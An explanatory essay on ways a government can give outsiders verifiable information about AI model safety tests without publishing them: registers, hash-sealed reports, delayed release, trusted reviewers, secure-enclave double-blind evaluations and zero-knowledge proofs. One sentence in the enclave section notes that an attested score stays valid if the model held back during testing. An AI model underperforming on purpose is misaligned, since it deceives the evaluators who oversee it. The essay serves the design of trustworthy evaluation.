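A government that won't publish a test result can still give outsiders some information about the test. It could list the test in a public register, seal the report and open it later, or let a few trusted people read it. It could also run the test in a way that lets others check the score without seeing the questions or the model. It can combine these methods, and most of them would need to be used with at least one other.

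### A public register

A minimum register would have a line for every frontier model that the state's companies release. Each line would list the model, the test dates, the tester, the areas tested and whether the company changed its release plans. The table shows an entry for Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections.

| Field | Entry | Which of the five questions it answers |
|---|---|---|
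| Model | Heron, released 1 June; the institute tested an earlier version | Which models, for this release only |
| Test dates | 11 to 19 May | When |
| Tester | The state's testing institute, a public body | By whom |
| Areas tested | Cyber misuse: yes. Biological misuse: no | How thoroughly, in part |
| Change to release plans | Date unchanged; the company added a filter against attack code | With what consequence, in part |

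The entry contains nothing that would help an attacker and doesn't reveal that Heron solved 22 of 40 tasks. But its "no" for biological misuse is enough to show that the state broke the example pledge.

The register shows which models were tested only if it also lists models that nobody tested. UK AISI's blog index, perhaps the nearest thing to a register today, doesn't list untested models. Some of its posts are undated, including the evaluations of GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, and the dates it does give are publication dates. It also mixes evaluations of named models with research papers, grants and partnerships.

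A register would need one fixed identifier for each model version, because Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Their own record format accepts incomplete entries to encourage people to use it. That is sensible for a voluntary database, but if the "biological misuse" field in a register were blank, readers wouldn't know whether the model had been tested for it, so the field should accept only yes or no.

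A register entry shows only that the state claims a test took place. Asking the developer to countersign it would help, since the developer knows whether the institute ever had access to the model, and faking a test would then require both the state and the developer to lie. But a government and its leading AI company may both want the public to believe that a test took place. The last field is also easy to game, since a company could present a filter it had always planned to add as a response to the test.

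An institute that writes entries only after its tests could quietly leave out embarrassing tests. Writing each entry before the test would prevent this, but it would tell competitors that a new model was coming unless the institute sealed the entry until the model's release.

### Sealing a report

To seal a report, the institute puts the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, so the string identifies the file.

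Suppose the institute finishes its report on Heron on 22 May. It adds a long random number to the end of the file, calculates the file's fingerprint and publishes the fingerprint in the register that day. It also sends the fingerprint to an institute abroad, so that nobody can later replace it. Heron goes on sale on 1 June. On 1 December the institute publishes the report with the random number, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint on a laptop. If an official had changed "22 of 40" to "12 of 40" in the meantime, the two fingerprints wouldn't match.

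The random number prevents guessing. A hash hides a private value only if the value is hard to guess, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which describes a design for running AI models on private data, states that a hash reveals nothing about the value behind it. If the report were a standard form with a score from 0 to 40 and one of five risk ratings, there would be only 41 × 5 = 205 possible reports. A competitor could calculate all 205 hashes in under a second and find the match. With a random number of 128 binary digits added to the end, each of those reports would have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible versions.

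If the fingerprints match in December, the report existed by 22 May, before the release, and nobody has altered it since. A match doesn't show that the report is true, because the institute could have written "12 of 40" in the first place. It also doesn't show anything about a model that has no fingerprint.

A fingerprint alone can't stop the institute from sealing two reports on Heron in May, one alarming and one mild, and opening whichever suits it in December. To prevent this, the register would have to allow only one fingerprint per test, number the fingerprints in order, and list an opening date for each. An institute that never opened a report would then have visibly missed a date it had set itself, which is much easier to criticise than ordinary silence.

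The institute could also seal each part of the result separately, with its own random number. On release day it could open the test dates and the areas tested. It could then open the scores in December and keep the tasks sealed permanently. Readers could check that each opened part came from the original report, and they would know how many parts were still sealed. With an ordinary redacted document, they have to trust that the visible text is unchanged.

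### Opening it after a fixed delay

Some reasons for secrecy expire, for example once a developer has blocked a jailbreak or launched a model. A rule that every report becomes public after, say, 90 days would cover these cases without anyone having to decide which reports to publish.

UK AISI already publishes some reports after a delay. Its report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out 25 days after the model's release. But the institute chose that interval, and it could have chosen never to publish. A fixed delay would remove that choice, so readers would have no reason to suspect the institute of holding back bad results for longer.

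A delay long enough to fix the flaws a test finds may be too long for the report to help buyers. A report on GPT-6 Astra published after a 90-day delay would have appeared when the model's successor was already on sale, though it would still have shown whether the state had tested the model. There may be no fixed delay that is safe for biology results, so those parts of a report would have to stay closed or go only to selected readers.

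Until the opening date, outsiders have only the information in the register and the fingerprint. A new minister might also cancel the promised publication. The institute could reduce that risk by leaving a copy of the results with a court or an allied institute, with instructions to publish it on the opening date. A developer that had not yet fixed a flaw could ask for more time, but the register should then give the reason and a new date, or extensions will gradually become the norm.

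### Letting a few people read it

A legislative committee, a panel of scientists with security clearance, or an allied institute could read the full reports and publish only its conclusions. It might state, for example, that nine models came out that year, that the country's own institute tested all nine before release, and that one test didn't cover biology.

The readers wouldn't have to read everything. Suppose the register has 20 entries, two of them false, and a reviewer checks five at random against the institute's records. The chance of missing both false entries is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or 55%, so the reviewer has a 45% chance of finding at least one. Checking ten entries raises that to 76%. The reviewer has to choose the entries, because the institute would choose true ones.

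Checking fingerprints would show the reviewer that the report is the one sealed in May, but not whether the institute tested the model properly. To judge that, the reviewer would need the test records, and most legislators would need technical staff to understand them. The public has to trust a verdict it can't check. The results may not stay secret either, since reporters quickly got access to the IAEA's restricted report on Iran.

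In its advice on the most sensitive material, the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators could send details of jailbreaks securely to the developer or to government bodies in the international network of institutes, and give the public a general description of the tests. For dangerous datasets, it recommends explaining how the evaluators built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, and showing the real questions only to vetted people who need them.

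### What the network's members share

The international network's public documents describe sharing methods but contain little about sharing findings on unreleased models, so the network may not give allies access to those findings.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the model the same public tests. On school mathematics, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and about 95% and 96% in the other two. The three institutes exchanged code and output logs and found differences in how their software read and limited the length of the model's answers. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

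On a reading test, the American institute got a score of 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, because it spent extra time on its instructions to the model. An ally who received only one of these scores could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, so a reader who sees the scores but not the logs may know less about the model than it appears.

In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led an exercise covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The members later renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations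 driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full ability and finding faults in their software. It covers only tests that software grades automatically. It leaves out the parts of evaluation that matter most for a pledge about cyber and biological misuse: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results.

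Some pairs of members have made further agreements. UK AISI lists a 2024 agreement with the American institute to run joint tests and share access to models, and a 2026 agreement with Australia to share research findings. An allied institute would probably need an agreement like the one between the UK and American institutes to vouch for another state's record. Thurnherr adds that institutes should keep reviewing what they share, because the factors behind those decisions keep changing.

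### Tests inside secure hardware

Developers don't want to give testers a model's weights, and testers don't want to give developers their held-out questions. The weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts what it holds in memory, can keep both the weights and the questions secret, even from the machine's owner.

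*Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out the steps for running a test in an enclave. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave, perhaps from a cloud company. The enclave produces a signed certificate containing the hash of the software running in it, which both sides can compare with the hash they expected. They upload the model and the questions, approve the code, and let it run. The only extra power the renting party gets is to switch the enclave off. A developer that rents the enclave could therefore stop a test, so the register entry should exist before the test starts.

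Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) added a public log in *Attestable Audits*. Their enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and anyone can look it up. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested. For Heron, this would have exposed the switch to a newer version at once. However, even a trivial edit changes the hash, so a mismatch can't show how much the difference matters.

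Their prototype was slow and ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. It used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. The compressed model got 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for the same processors without the enclave.

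Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A test of 600 questions that used 2,000 tokens each would come to 1.2 million tokens and cost about $70 in the enclave. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, it would take seven and a half days on one machine, which is most of the nine days that Heron's testers had. The same test would take less than two hours on the GPU.

Enclaves on GPUs should be much faster, but estimates differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expected computation to take perhaps five times as long as normal, while Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, cite a slowdown of under 5%. In 2024, Trask's team ran a trial on a GPU enclave with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one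 call, and all but 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent agreeing on and approving the calculation. Real secrets and longer code would presumably need much more discussion.

The next trial used material that was actually confidential. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini model in an enclave, where Google couldn't see the questions and the testers couldn't see the weights. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, identifies the testers in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* as Singapore's AI Safety Institute and an organisation called AVERI. The institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons.

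Singapore's institute is a public body, so this comes close to what the example pledge asks for. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model already on sale and not one of the most capable of its time. Google's own cloud also hosted the enclave. The design shouldn't require the testers to trust the cloud company, but they must trust the chipmakers and whoever checks the certificates. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on different makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But every extra enclave is another place from which the model or the questions could leak.

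All three trials sent prompts to a model and scored its answers. None gave a model a network to attack, as UK AISI's cyber ranges do. A range with many computers would be much harder to fit into an enclave. An attested score also shows only what the model did with the prompts it was given, so the certificate would be just as valid if the tester wrote poor prompts or the model held back. American officials seem to think the approach is worth pursuing, since NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on tests whose data, models or questions must stay confidential.

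### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, would remove the need to trust a chip maker. In the version described in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a code that identifies them without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on agreed text and produces a proof that the committed weights give the stated result. An auditor can check the proof to confirm the result without learning anything else about the weights.

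In that scheme the developer does the calculation, so it must see the test text, and a held-out test would stop being held-out after one use. An enclave can run the test without showing the developer the text.

The other obstacle is that producing such a proof still takes too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper treats these proofs as a medium- to long-term alternative to enclaves.

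*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a design for a bank to prove to its supervisor that a lending model meets an agreed fairness threshold. A number supplied by the examiner determines which rows of data the proof covers, so the bank can't choose favorable ones. An AI institute could control the selection of test data in the same way and have a developer prove that a model stayed below a danger threshold without revealing the score.

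In the working version of the bank design, though, the examiner can't independently check the proof against weights that the bank discloses separately. The proof shows only that some set of weights produced the result, and that the proof fits a key the examiner already holds. If an AI test had the same gap, a developer might prove a reassuring score for a weaker model than the one it sells.
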